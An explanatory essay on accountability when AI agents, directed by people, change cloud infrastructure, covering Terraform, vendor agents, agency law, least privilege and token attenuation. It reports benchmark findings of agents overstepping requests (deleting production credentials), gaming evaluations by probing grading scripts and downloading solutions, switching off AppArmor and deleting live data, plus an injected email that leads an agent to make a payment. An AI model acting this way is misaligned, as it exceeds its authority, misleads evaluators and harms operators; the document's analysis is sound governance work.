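# Accountability when people direct AI agents that change computing infrastructure

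## From a person's request to a change in running systems

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. Companies increasingly use agents to create, alter and delete the servers, networks and databases on which websites and business software run, work that engineers used to do themselves. A delegation chain is the sequence that runs from the person who makes a request, through one or more agents, to the tool that makes the change. Other people are usually involved too. Someone set up the agent and gave it access, someone else may have approved the change, and the machines often belong to another company. If the agent deletes the wrong server, any of them may owe an explanation. Accountability is the duty to give that explanation to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Who is accountable,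 and for what, depends a good deal on technical details, such as which program deleted the server and whose key it used.

### Infrastructure as code

Companies rent much of their computing infrastructure from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which own the physical machines. Customers create and delete virtual servers on these machines by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that its systems accept from other programs. Each request carries a credential, a key, token or role that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The provider keeps a log of these requests, which AWS calls CloudTrail.

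People can send these requests by clicking through a web console or typing commands. With infrastructure as code, they instead write text files describing what should exist, and a program works out which requests to send. The dominant program of this kind is HashiCorp's Terraform, which has a 62% market share according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

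The text files are Terraform's configuration. A few lines might specify five servers of a certain size on a certain network. Terraform also keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages. HashiCorp's *State* says the file's main purpose is to link each item in the configuration to a real object at the provider, so that "test server 3" in the text corresponds to one particular machine with its own identifier. Without the state file, Terraform would need some other database to hold this mapping, even if it inspected the real infrastructure on every run, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*.

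Three commands do most of the work:

- `terraform plan` updates the state from the real infrastructure, compares it with the configuration and prints the actions that would bring the two into line. It changes nothing in the cloud.
- `terraform apply` carries those actions out. If an engineer has taken a server out of the configuration, the plan contains a deletion and apply performs it.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything that the state file lists, unless the user narrows it to particular resources.

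The apply and destroy commands normally show the plan and wait for someone to type "yes", but a single command-line option skips this confirmation.

A wrong state file is therefore dangerous. If the file is empty, Terraform has no record of the servers already running and plans to create them all again. If the file belongs to another project and the credential in use can reach that project, a destroy command deletes that project's servers.

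Terraform's configuration can also miss changes made outside Terraform. Engineers at a major cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that people often make such changes, for instance to fix an outage quickly or to try out settings. If they alter a server that Terraform manages, the next apply may restore the old settings. If they create a new server by hand, Terraform has no record of it. But all changes, including those made with Terraform, end in calls to the provider's API, which the provider's audit service records. Yang and colleagues built a system that reads these calls and updates the configuration to match. The calls do not state what the engineer was trying to do, so the system needs a language model to infer it. On a first attempt, it got about 80% of 372 test scenarios right.

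Larger teams usually run apply through a deployment pipeline, an automated series of steps that a change must pass through before it reaches running systems, rather than from a laptop. In the pipeline that HashiCorp sells, an engineer merges a change into the company's shared code, which starts a plan, a cost estimate, a check against written policies and then the apply. The team can add an approval gate, a point at which the change waits until a person or a written rule allows it. Each run gets a credential that expires when the run ends, and the service keeps the plan, the policy results and the approvals as a run history. HashiCorp reports that agents now write the configuration, propose changes and start runs "without a person stepping through each one". The company has a commercial interest in promoting its pipeline, but it acknowledges that the controls are only as strong as the boundaries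 each team configures.

### The layers of a chain

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the parties to a chain into what they call a principal hierarchy. A principal is anyone or anything whose authority, identity or accountability matters when an agent calls a tool. They number five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human user, or requester, whose request starts the chain.
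- Layer 1 is the deployer, the organisation that sets up the agent, gives it tools and credentials, and sets its rules.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, or orchestrator, which interprets the request and breaks it into tasks.
- Layer 3 holds the sub-agents, further agents that the orchestrator starts for parts of the work.
- Layer 4 holds the tool endpoints, such as APIs and databases, which execute the operation.

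In infrastructure work, the tool and the infrastructure provider are better treated as separate parties. Terraform is a tool that the deployer runs, but the API it calls belongs to the infrastructure provider, a separate company with its own contract and logs. This makes six parties: requester, deployer, agent, sub-agent, tool and infrastructure provider.

The top of the hierarchy fits infrastructure work less well. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, with the deployer one step down. That suits a customer who asks an agent to book a flight. But an engineer at work has authority over the company's servers only because the company, which is also the deployer, granted it. They allow for this by noting that a user may ask for something the deployer's policy prohibits, but the numbering of the hierarchy obscures it.

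Their most useful distinction is between two graphs, or diagrams of points and connections. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. Authority should never grow from one step to the next, a rule known as attenuation. The information graph (they call it the information and provenance graph) shows where content came from and where it can flow. It covers the user's instructions, retrieved documents, the agent's stored memories, and tool output.

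An email inbox appears in both the delegation graph and the information graph. It is a target in the delegation graph because the agent has authority to read it, and a source in the information graph because the agent takes in text from it. A stranger who emails instructions to the inbox appears only in the information graph, because they can influence the agent but have no authority over it. The same problem can occur within infrastructure. For example, a contractor may have labelled a server "temporary, safe to delete" two years ago. An agent that reads the label may act on it, even though the contractor never had the authority to order a deletion and may not have meant to.

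Surapani and colleagues want a check at each tool call, because that is where the two graphs meet. The check must establish whether the chain holds enough authority for this operation on this target, and whether the content that prompted the call should have been allowed to prompt it. Security engineers are familiar with checking authority, but checking the content is much harder. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, and the command it produces does not show which sentence led to it.

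### What sets a chain going

The simplest way to start is with a chat message. AWS sells an operations agent called AWS Ops Agent (until recently DevOps Agent), which engineers can question in the chat program Slack. A pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect, can also start the process, because customers can have the agent examine every one automatically. Since September 14, 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers have been able to run their own agents whenever a connected service reports an event, which could include a new comment on a pull request if the code-hosting service reports comments. Agents can also run on a schedule, and AWS suggests a daily report on database health. Other agents can trigger an investigation too, in which case the delegator, meaning the party that hands on the task at that step, is a program.

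Unlike a person's request, an alert can start an agent's work while everyone is asleep. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, describes an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use on a production service. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.) The agent acknowledges the alert and finds memory at 94% and rising, with no recent deployments. It retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and it proposes another restart. In Review mode, the agent waits for a person to press Approve before it restarts the service, while in Autonomous mode it restarts the service immediately.

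In a chain of the second kind, the closest thing to a requester is the person who chose the alert's threshold and wrote the response plan, possibly a year earlier. Surapani and colleagues define Layer 0 broadly enough to include that person. But that person asked for a general type of response to a type of problem, and did not know about this particular restart.

### What the providers let their agents do

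Microsoft describes the agent with the broadest powers. It can run any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line program, within the permissions that the deployer assigns, which are read-only by default. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the run mode determines whether it must ask for approval first. The agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task defaults to Autonomous. Unless the deployer changes the setting on an incident plan, the agent therefore acts without asking, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

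AWS began more cautiously, with an agent that could only read until August 25, 2026. That day AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify anything are off by default, and each one needs an operator's approval. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days later on two broken networks. One needed a new firewall rule. The role that Takayama had given the agent permitted this change, but the agent refused because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The other network was missing a route, which the agent added after Takayama pressed Approve.

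Google's Gemini Cloud Assist can investigate alerts in the background, but these investigations change nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* for April 2026. However, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that lets other programs ask its operations agent to apply or patch the settings of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs packaged applications.

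AWS and Microsoft both bar their agents from deleting resources. Microsoft's agent never runs a delete or remove command and sends the user to the web portal instead. AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even when its role permits it and an operator has approved. According to Takayama, the reasoning is that operators should delete resources themselves, with their own credentials. Microsoft's description does leave its agent free to shut down a server, which is not deletion.

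These limits belong to particular products. A company that connects a general-purpose coding agent to Terraform or to `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line program, has only the limits it builds itself.

### An example: the unused test servers

In an invented case of that last sort, an engineer at a retailer types "remove the unused test servers" into the team's chat. The company's platform team set up the agent some months ago and is, in effect, the deployer. The platform team gave the agent a read-only role covering the whole cloud account and a token for proposing changes to the Terraform configuration. It also required one of its members to approve any plan containing a deletion.

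The agent has to decide what counts as a test server, what counts as unused, and whether "remove" means switching off or deleting. It chooses deleting and starts a sub-agent to draw up a list. The sub-agent finds nine servers labelled "test", checks their activity over the past 14 days, a period nobody specified, and returns the six with almost none. One of the six runs a billing test on the first of every month and was idle for the whole period. The engineer meant three servers left over from a project that ended last week.

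Someone created one of the six servers by hand, so it isn't in the configuration or the state file. The agent cannot remove it through Terraform, and its own role cannot delete anything, so it mentions the server in its reply and leaves it alone. The agent removes the other five from the configuration, including the one with the billing test, and opens a pull request. The pipeline runs a plan, which shows nothing to add, nothing to change and five servers to destroy. A platform engineer reads the plan, sees five servers labelled "test" and approves. Terraform sends five deletion requests, the provider's systems check the pipeline's role and delete the servers, and Terraform removes them from its state file.

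| Party | Credential used | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (the engineer) | Chat login | The message |
| Deployer (the platform team) | Administrator accounts, months earlier | The agent's settings and rules, with past versions if the team keeps them |
| Agent | Token for proposing code changes | The pull request, and a log of its steps if the deployer saves one |
| Sub-agent | The agent's read-only role | Read requests in the provider's log, where that log covers them; the choice of 14 days only in the agent's own log |
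| Approver (a platform engineer) | Pipeline login | An approval in the run history |
| Tool (Terraform in the pipeline) | Short-lived role for this run | The plan and the result in the run history; the new state file |
| Infrastructure provider | None of its own; it checks the pipeline's role | Five deletions in its log, under the pipeline's role |

The last row contains neither the engineer's name nor the word "unused". *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general defect of cloud management. The caller knows the purpose of the change but sees only part of the shared infrastructure, while the provider has its full state but receives isolated API calls that don't include the purpose.

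The loss gets worse when several agents work at once. Li and colleagues describe a case in which agent A has to delete a virtual server permanently, while agent B has to replace the same server by deleting and recreating it. If B deletes the server first, A's attempt fails because the server is gone. B then creates the replacement, and A, still retrying, deletes that. If A deletes the server first, B finds it gone and creates a new one, so the server that A was supposed to remove is back. Each agent has done what someone asked of it, but the result depends on timing, and no person chose it.

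### How this differs from a script

Engineers automated deletions long before agents existed. The simplest script for the retailer's job would contain the identifiers of three servers and a delete command for each. A person would choose every command in advance, and the script would issue the same commands each time it ran.

Microsoft contrasts its agent with scripts on this point, saying that the same symptom may lead the agent to a restart on one occasion and to extra capacity on another. The contrast is fair but a little too sharp, since many scripts contain rules instead of lists. A script that deletes every server labeled "test" that has been idle for 14 days would also have selected the billing server, even though its author never picked that server. But the author would have picked the 14 days, and a colleague could have read the rule beforehand and asked about monthly jobs. The agent's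 rule did not exist until after the engineer had made the request, and on another day the sub-agent might choose 30 days or use the date of the last login.

Terraform is more like a script than an agent, although it also works out steps that nobody typed. The same version of Terraform will produce the same plan if the configuration, state file and cloud are the same. The unpredictable part of the retailer's chain came earlier, when the agent and its sub-agent turned five words into a list of servers. When the plan reached the platform engineer, that list looked like any other proposed change.

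## What a request hands to the agent and what it does not

Delegation means giving another party a task, some choice over how to do it, and the authority to act on that choice. The retailer's engineer who typed "remove the unused test servers" was delegating, because the engineer specified a result and left the agent to work out which servers met that description.

A plain instruction such as "delete server test-3" leaves the recipient nothing to work out. They can comply or object, but the sender has already picked the target. A script may contain choices, but its author made them before anyone ran it. Hiring a contractor is closer to using an agent, since contractors also decide how to do the work. But a contractor is a person or company that can turn the job down, promise a result and pay for damage.

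Clients also have less control over contractors than deployers have over AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American case law, treats a worker as an employee if the person they work for has the right to direct how they do the job. By that test, an AI agent looks more like an employee than a contractor, because the deployer chooses its tools, writes its rules and can stop it partway through a task.

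Instruction and delegation differ by degree, and a requester can move from one to the other without noticing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes atomic execution, in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. "Restart the payment service" is nearly atomic at a company with one payment service, but at a company with twelve, the agent has to choose which to restart.

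### The task, the means and the duty to answer

A request can pass on a task, the authority to use certain means, and the duty to answer for the result, but it often passes on only some of these.

The agent takes on the task when it accepts the request. Authority is harder to trace, because a requester cannot pass on more than they have, and in infrastructure work the agent's access usually comes from someone else. The engineer's message gave the agent a purpose but no access, because the platform team had already set that up.

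An agent's access does not determine what it has authority to do. A hotel cleaner's key opens every room on the floor, but the hotel has not authorised the cleaner to read the guests' letters. Likewise, an agent whose credential can delete any server in the account still needs a reason to delete a particular one, and that reason must be traceable to someone entitled to give it.

A person who delegates a task still has to answer for it. When a manager gives a job to a junior colleague and it goes wrong, the junior has to explain the work and the manager has to explain the choice of junior. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, writes that one function of agency law is to keep principals from escaping the consequences of their choices by acting through agents. Delegating to another person therefore adds someone who must answer. An AI agent can produce an account of what it did, which may be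 useful, but nobody can sue it or make it pay, so the engineer and the platform team still have to answer for their own parts and no one else is added.

### What careful delegation would require

The engineer's five-word request falls far short of what Tomašev and colleagues call intelligent delegation. They define it as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and gives the parties ways to establish trust. Including accountability makes more sense in the future market they have in mind, where agents build up reputations and post bonds that they forfeit if they fail, than it does for the retailer's agent, which has no bond to forfeit.

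They list eleven properties of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Three matter most for infrastructure:

- Criticality is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly.
- Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the result.
- Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Deleting a database is one of their examples of an irreversible task.

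Criticality, verifiability and reversibility are all hard to judge from the request alone. The retailer's servers seemed unimportant because someone had labelled them "test", yet one of them ran the monthly billing test. Confirming that the five servers are gone is easy, but confirming that they were unused means finding out who relied on them. Terraform can rebuild a server from an old configuration, but it can't restore the data on the disk unless somebody kept a copy.

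Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split it into smaller tasks until that is possible. The retailer's request is easy to split. The agent could first list the test servers with their last activity and scheduled jobs, which the engineer can check, and then delete the ones the engineer names. This would have taken one more message, but it would probably have saved the billing server.

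They also accept that tasks with low criticality, high certainty and a short duration are too small to justify this overhead. Clearing out test servers looks like such a task, but the agent would discover the monthly job only by making the enquiries that the exemption allows it to skip.

### How a misunderstanding travels

An agent that doesn't make those enquiries is working inside what Tomašev and colleagues call its zone of indifference. The term comes from the study of human organisations and means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that in current AI systems, safety training and the deployer's instructions set the zone's limits, and the model complies with anything that doesn't trigger a hard violation. An instruction to delete a server labelled "test" doesn't trigger one, so the agent carries it out.

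They claim this becomes more dangerous as chains lengthen. If agent A misreads a request slightly and passes the task to B, which passes part of it to C, a broad zone of indifference lets the error through at every step. They propose that agents recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to question, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person.

The arithmetic supports their claim if no later step corrects a mistake. If each handover preserved the requester's meaning 95% of the time, three handovers would preserve it about 86% of the time. But later steps can correct mistakes. The retailer's sub-agent was best placed to notice the billing job because it was examining the servers, but it reported only their recent activity because that was how it had interpreted its part of the task. Tomašev and colleagues support their claim with an analogy to human organisations, not a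 measurement. The claim seems most plausible when each agent in a chain passes down a task without the reason for it.

### Does asking for an end authorise the means?

Suppose the engineer complains about the billing server and the platform team replies, "You asked for it." The reply depends on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The requester asked for an end.
2. Whoever asks for an end authorises the means to it.
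3. The requester left the choice of means to the agent.
4. The agent chose this action as a means to that end.
5. Therefore the requester authorised this action.

Madison used a version of premise 2 in *Federalist, no. 44*, when he defended the powers of the proposed American Congress in 1788. He called it an axiom of law and reason that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised", but in the next clause he restated the axiom as covering every particular power *necessary* for the end. An agent's choice of an action doesn't make the action necessary, so if premise 2 covers only necessary means, premise 4 is too weak to yield the conclusion. If premise 2 covers any means whatever, it is no longer Madison's axiom, and it is hard to believe.

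The law lets human agents do somewhat more than what is necessary, since delegation would otherwise be useless. Under section 2319 of the California Civil Code, an agent may do everything "necessary or proper and usual" in the ordinary course of business to achieve the purpose of the delegation. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law school text, quotes the Restatement's similar rule, which covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the owner's behalf. Someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes may use a wrench without asking, but may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

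Premise 3 does not support the stronger version, because people who leave the choice of means to someone are usually letting them choose among acceptable means. Under section 2322 of the California Civil Code, a general authority, however broad, does not let an agent define the scope of the agency.

In law, the requester authorises means that are necessary or usual, and that a reasonable person in the agent's position would think the requester wanted. These rules are about people, so it makes sense to compare an AI agent with a careful human operator who has the same information and access.

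People can owe an explanation for acts they never authorised. If a requester chose a system known to improvise and benefits from using it, that may be a good reason to make them answer for a bad outcome, but it does not mean they authorised everything the system did. Agents should not be limited to what a request literally covers, either. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* explains that nobody can fully specify a task and still benefit from the delegate's local knowledge, and that a helpful delegate often has to go beyond the literal request.

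### Ambiguous requests

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products in the test deleted the credentials.

Their benchmark contains 500 such scenarios, all with harmless requests that an agent can fulfil without overstepping. An agent counts as overeager if it changes something, or reads something sensitive, that the prompt did not explicitly or implicitly authorise. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped on a set of scenarios whose prompts stated the permitted scope. When the researchers removed only that statement from the prompts, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios.

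The choice of product mattered even more. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it, while the other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. A requester can write a clearer message, but the deployer often decides whether the agent will ask when the message is unclear.

*SNARE* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 19.51% across twenty pairings of product and model. Neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt them. The benchmark's designers also had to decide what each prompt implicitly authorised, which is often the point in dispute.

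Under the legal test, an agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably believe, so a reasonable mistake can fall within that authority. The requester's carelessness can also widen it, because the California Civil Code's *Authority Of Agents* (2009) includes in actual authority what a principal "by want of ordinary care" allows the agent to believe it has. If 14 days without activity were a fair test of disuse, the retailer's engineer would have authorised the deletion of the billing server without wanting it. But monthly jobs are common, and a careful operator would have checked for them or shown the engineer the list before taking an irreversible step. On balance, the request did not cover that server, although the engineer could have prevented the problem by naming the three servers to delete.

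### Destructive shortcuts

More alarmingly, an agent may understand the goal but reach it by destroying something the requester needs. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this behaviour in infrastructure work. Agents were given twelve tasks on real and virtual machines, such as restoring power to a machine, repairing a storage array and recovering a damaged database. They worked without human intervention and had root privileges, meaning full control of the system, and usually 30 minutes. Each of 18 combinations of agent product and model attempted every task three times, with a fresh environment for each attempt.

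Afterwards, automated checks that the agents couldn't see scored the state of the systems, with partial credit. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. The best combination, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

Agents were much better at getting a service working than at cleaning up afterwards. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of the checks on whether it would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of the checks on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents almost always left the open-incident marker in place. A human operator there would have regarded closing the incident as part of the repair, so a request can imply duties as well as authority.

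Gao and colleagues also audited the commands. A language model reviewed the saved logs for seven kinds of danger, including destructive file operations, network disruption and unsafe restarts. The audit flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, or 0.16%:

| Kind of action | Commands flagged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the evaluation | 22 | Listing the folders that held the tests; running the grading script; downloading the published solution |
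| Destructive file operations | 3 | Deleting live copies of data in a Cassandra database; wiping a machine so that it would rejoin its cluster |
| Bypassing safety or privilege controls | 2 | Switching off AppArmor, a Linux security feature, across a seven-machine storage system |

Most of the flagged commands were closer to cheating on an exam than to damaging a server. Of the 22 probing commands, 19 came from a single database task. Only five of the flagged commands were of the more obviously dangerous kinds.

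The 0.16% figure is mildly reassuring about how often agents choose a blatantly destructive command, but it is not a rate of harm. Most commands an operator types are harmless inspection, so the share flagged will be small even if many jobs include one bad step. Flagged commands appeared in 16 of the 515 attempts with logs, about 3%. The other 133 scheduled attempts had no logs, and they were unevenly distributed. One combination had logs for only 1 of its 36 attempts.

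An unflagged command may also have been dangerous. Gao and colleagues kept the reviewing model's positive findings but no complete record of the commands it cleared, and they warn that it can miss or misclassify actions. Their other results suggest that it did miss some. On the database task, opening the database before copying its recovery log could destroy the evidence needed for the repair. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once, yet only two have any flag for a destructive file operation. A reviewer searching for dangerous-looking commands could easily miss the mistake because opening a database looks like a harmless way to diagnose a problem.

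The five dangerous commands are a good test of the argument about means. Switching off AppArmor everywhere to get around one rule set was unnecessary, because other attempts dealt with that obstacle more narrowly. Deleting live data to repair a database defeats the purpose of the request. Someone who asks for a repair has not authorised either action. The probing is less clear, because an engineer who finds a published fix for a broken database has done nothing wrong. It becomes cheating only because the requester wanted to know whether the agent could find the fix itself. This challenges premise 1, because the end was a fair test as well as a working database.

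### Prohibitions

If the engineer had written "remove the unused test servers, but don't delete anything", the argument would fail. Under the California Civil Code, if a principal grants authority in both general and specific language, the general language can't give the agent more power than the specific language does. The American Law Institute also lists an agent's duty to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. An agent that deleted a server after that message would be acting without the engineer's authority, even if the deletion served the engineer's stated goal.

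Section 2320 of the California Civil Code lets a human agent disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. This exception could matter for an AI agent in a fast-moving outage, because the agent can send a message in a second but may wait an hour for an answer. It doesn't apply to idle test servers, which can wait until morning.

A longer list of prohibitions can still imply that anything omitted is allowed. Madison made this objection to listing the powers that Congress should not have. For example, a rule may forbid only `terraform destroy`, but removing servers from the configuration and running `terraform apply` also deletes them. A reasonable person would understand that the rule covers both. Requesters and deployers can make this easier for an agent to recognize by stating what they want to protect, as well as which commands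 they forbid.

### A sub-agent the requester never knew of

The engineer did not know that a second agent would choose the 14-day threshold. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code allows a human agent to delegate an act in only four cases: the act is purely mechanical, the agent cannot lawfully do it but the sub-agent can, local custom allows delegation, or the principal has specially authorised it. Measuring server activity is mechanical, but deciding how much inactivity counts as disuse is not. Custom is a better justification, since many agent products now routinely start sub-agents. The platform team also accepted delegation when it set up an agent that could start sub-agents, even if the engineer never heard about it.

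The engineer therefore has little reason to complain just because they didn't know about the sub-agent. It matters more whether the sub-agent kept to the task and who was supposed to check its work. According to Tomašev and colleagues, if A delegates to B and B to C, B must verify C's work and cannot escape accountability by blaming C. Under the Restatement, too, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. In the retailer's chain, B is software that the platform team runs, so somebody on that team has to explain why it accepted a list of servers without checking how the sub-agent had chosen them.

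A deployer can also decide beforehand how many times agents may pass their authority on. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a depth-bounded delegation, in which a number *K* sets this limit. With *K* = 0, the first agent must do the work itself, while *K* = 1 allows one further step. The limit does not improve the judgement within the chain, however, and the retailer's mistake took only one step.

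### A run that an alert starts

In Microsoft's example of the 3:47 a.m. memory alert, the person who wrote the response plan wanted the service to stay up and could expect the agent to restart it. Restarting is a usual way to keep a service up, so the plan authorises the restart even if the person who wrote it doesn't know about the restart.

But under the Restatement, actual authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose that colleagues have begun moving the service's data to a new database that night, and a restart would corrupt the transfer. The plan still permits a restart, and the agent's credential still works. If the agent can see the transfer in progress, it should conclude that the plan's author would object, and it should wake someone up. If nobody gave it access to that information, it may reasonably restart the service,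 and the people who left the plan in effect during the move must answer for the damage.

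## Whose permissions the agent uses

The agent in the overnight restart could keep using its credential after its authority ended, because Azure checks only whether the agent's role permits a restart.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction between the tools an agent can call and the calls it is permitted to make. They describe an assistant preparing a report from approved records. Its permission to read the records doesn't include permission to send them to an outside service for processing. The assistant could produce a report with or without the outside service, so a finished report doesn't prove that it stayed within its authority.

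### The confused deputy

Suppose the retailer's platform team gives its agent a role that can delete any server, because platform engineers use the agent to retire old machines. An intern with no right to delete anything asks the agent to remove a production server. The agent sends the request under its own role. That role passes every check, so the provider deletes the server without anyone having stolen a password.

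Norman Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988. The deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and takes requests from another. Surapani and colleagues explain that it is confused because it can't tell which of its authorities applies to a given request. They think agents make the problem worse. A language model decides by interpreting text, so its decisions are hard to predict, and its authority may come from several people and companies at once.

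In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the task was only to read. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. The payment service can identify the caller but can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Training the model to ignore such emails helps, but an attacker can keep trying. If the agent had no route to a payment tool while reading the inbox, the email couldn't cause a payment even if the agent followed its instructions.

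### Least privilege

That remedy applies least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Surapani and colleagues trace the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. They apply it to agents at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which targets and values the agent may supply, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

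To grant an agent only the permissions it needs, someone has to know what the job requires. But an agent chooses its operations as it goes, and Zhou and Zhang point out that different plans for the same goal need different permissions. The retailer's agent can remove a server by proposing a change to the Terraform configuration or by calling the provider's delete command, and the two methods need quite different access. The deployer can grant the minimum only after choosing the plan, which is part of the work it wanted to hand over. The deployer may be tempted to grant enough access for any plan instead.

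### Three ways to give an agent access

A coding agent that an engineer starts on a laptop often has all of the engineer's permissions, because it runs commands in the engineer's terminal with the logins already there. Ibrahim and Li call this full delegation and equate it with impersonation. Full delegation prevents the intern's trick, since an intern's agent can do only what the intern can. But it also gives an engineer's agent rights that the engineer might use only twice a year and with great care.

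A deployer can instead give the agent a service account, an identity that belongs to software. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents, works this way. The deployer can make the account's role narrower than any employee's and can withdraw it without locking anyone out. However, the same role serves everyone who can send the agent a message, which is how the intern succeeded. Surapani and colleagues add that when one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works under permissions attached to the role, with no narrowing to match what the user delegated. (Some newer tokens name both the user and the agent, which matters most for attribution.)

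The third arrangement is a short-lived credential for one task, which the system issues after checking the user, the policy and the action that the agent proposes. The agent already needs a credential to request this one. Surapani and colleagues solve this problem with a separate starting identity that proves which program is asking but doesn't carry the authority to act.

The hosting company Railway offers something close to this. An agent that connects through Railway's server for AI tools receives a token covering only the workspaces or projects that the user picks. The token never grants more access than the user's own role, and it expires within an hour. If the user withdraws access, the agent cannot renew the token, but the current token may keep working until it expires.

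A short expiry time mainly protects against someone finding the credential later. A credential that lasts an hour still gives an agent ample time to delete a database, and it stays valid even if the task finishes or changes after five minutes. For infrastructure work, a sensible combination would be a read-only service account for investigation and a task credential, limited to named resources, for making the change.

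### Attenuation

Whichever arrangement a deployer chooses, an agent should be able to perform an operation only if it passes three tests. Let *U* be the set of operations that the user may perform, *A* the set that the agent may perform, and *T* the set that the task needs. The effective permission is their intersection:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose the retailer lets an agent clean up test servers directly, without going through Terraform:

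| Operation | User may (*U*) | Agent may (*A*) | Task needs (*T*) | Effective (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read server activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read job schedules | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Resize test servers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete test servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete production servers | No | Yes | No | No |

The task set *T* excludes resizing because nobody asked for it, even though the user and the agent are both allowed to do it. The user set *U* matters when the request itself exceeds the user's permissions. If the engineer asked the agent to delete a production server, *T* would include that deletion, and only *U* would exclude it. In the intern's case, the agent was not limited to actions in *U*.

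The missing job schedules show that *E* can also be too small. Without the schedules, the agent can't discover the monthly billing test, but it can still delete the server that runs the test. An agent in this position should stop and ask for the schedules. Cutting an agent's permissions without checking what information it needs to decide safely can make it more dangerous.

Attenuation extends the restriction down the chain. If *S*₀ is the scope of the first agent and *Sᵢ* the scope at step *i*, then

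*Sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Sᵢ*

The first agent starts with *S*₀ = *E* = {list, read activity, delete test servers}. It needs a sub-agent only to list the idle machines, so it passes on *S*₁ = {list, read activity}. Every later agent in the chain can perform at most those two operations.

The rule stops permissions from growing as agents pass them on, but it doesn't require them to narrow, since a set is a subset of itself. Every agent in a chain can pass on the power to delete without breaking the rule. The sets should specify targets as well as actions. For example, permission to "delete test servers" covers the billing machine, which permission to "delete test-1, test-2 and test-3" would exclude.

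### Tokens that can only get narrower

Agents cannot be relied on to enforce rules about sets of permissions on one another, so the system needs another way to enforce them. In capability-based security, a credential identifies a resource and grants the authority to use it, and its holder can pass on a weaker version. Macaroons, a token design published in 2014, let a holder weaken a token by attaching conditions called caveats.

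The service that issues a macaroon keeps a secret key *k* and computes a signature *s*₀ = H(*k*, identifier). H is a keyed hash, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone holding the macaroon can add a caveat *c*₁ without contacting the service, by computing *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passing on *s*₁ in place of *s*₀.

Suppose the retailer's agent holds a macaroon with the caveat "test servers only" and the signature *s*₁. Before starting the sub-agent, it adds a second caveat, *c*₂, "list and read activity only", and computes *s*₂ = H(*s*₁, *c*₂). The sub-agent receives the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. To remove the second caveat, it would have to present *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the signatures, reject a macaroon whose signature doesn't match, and refuse any request that breaks a caveat.

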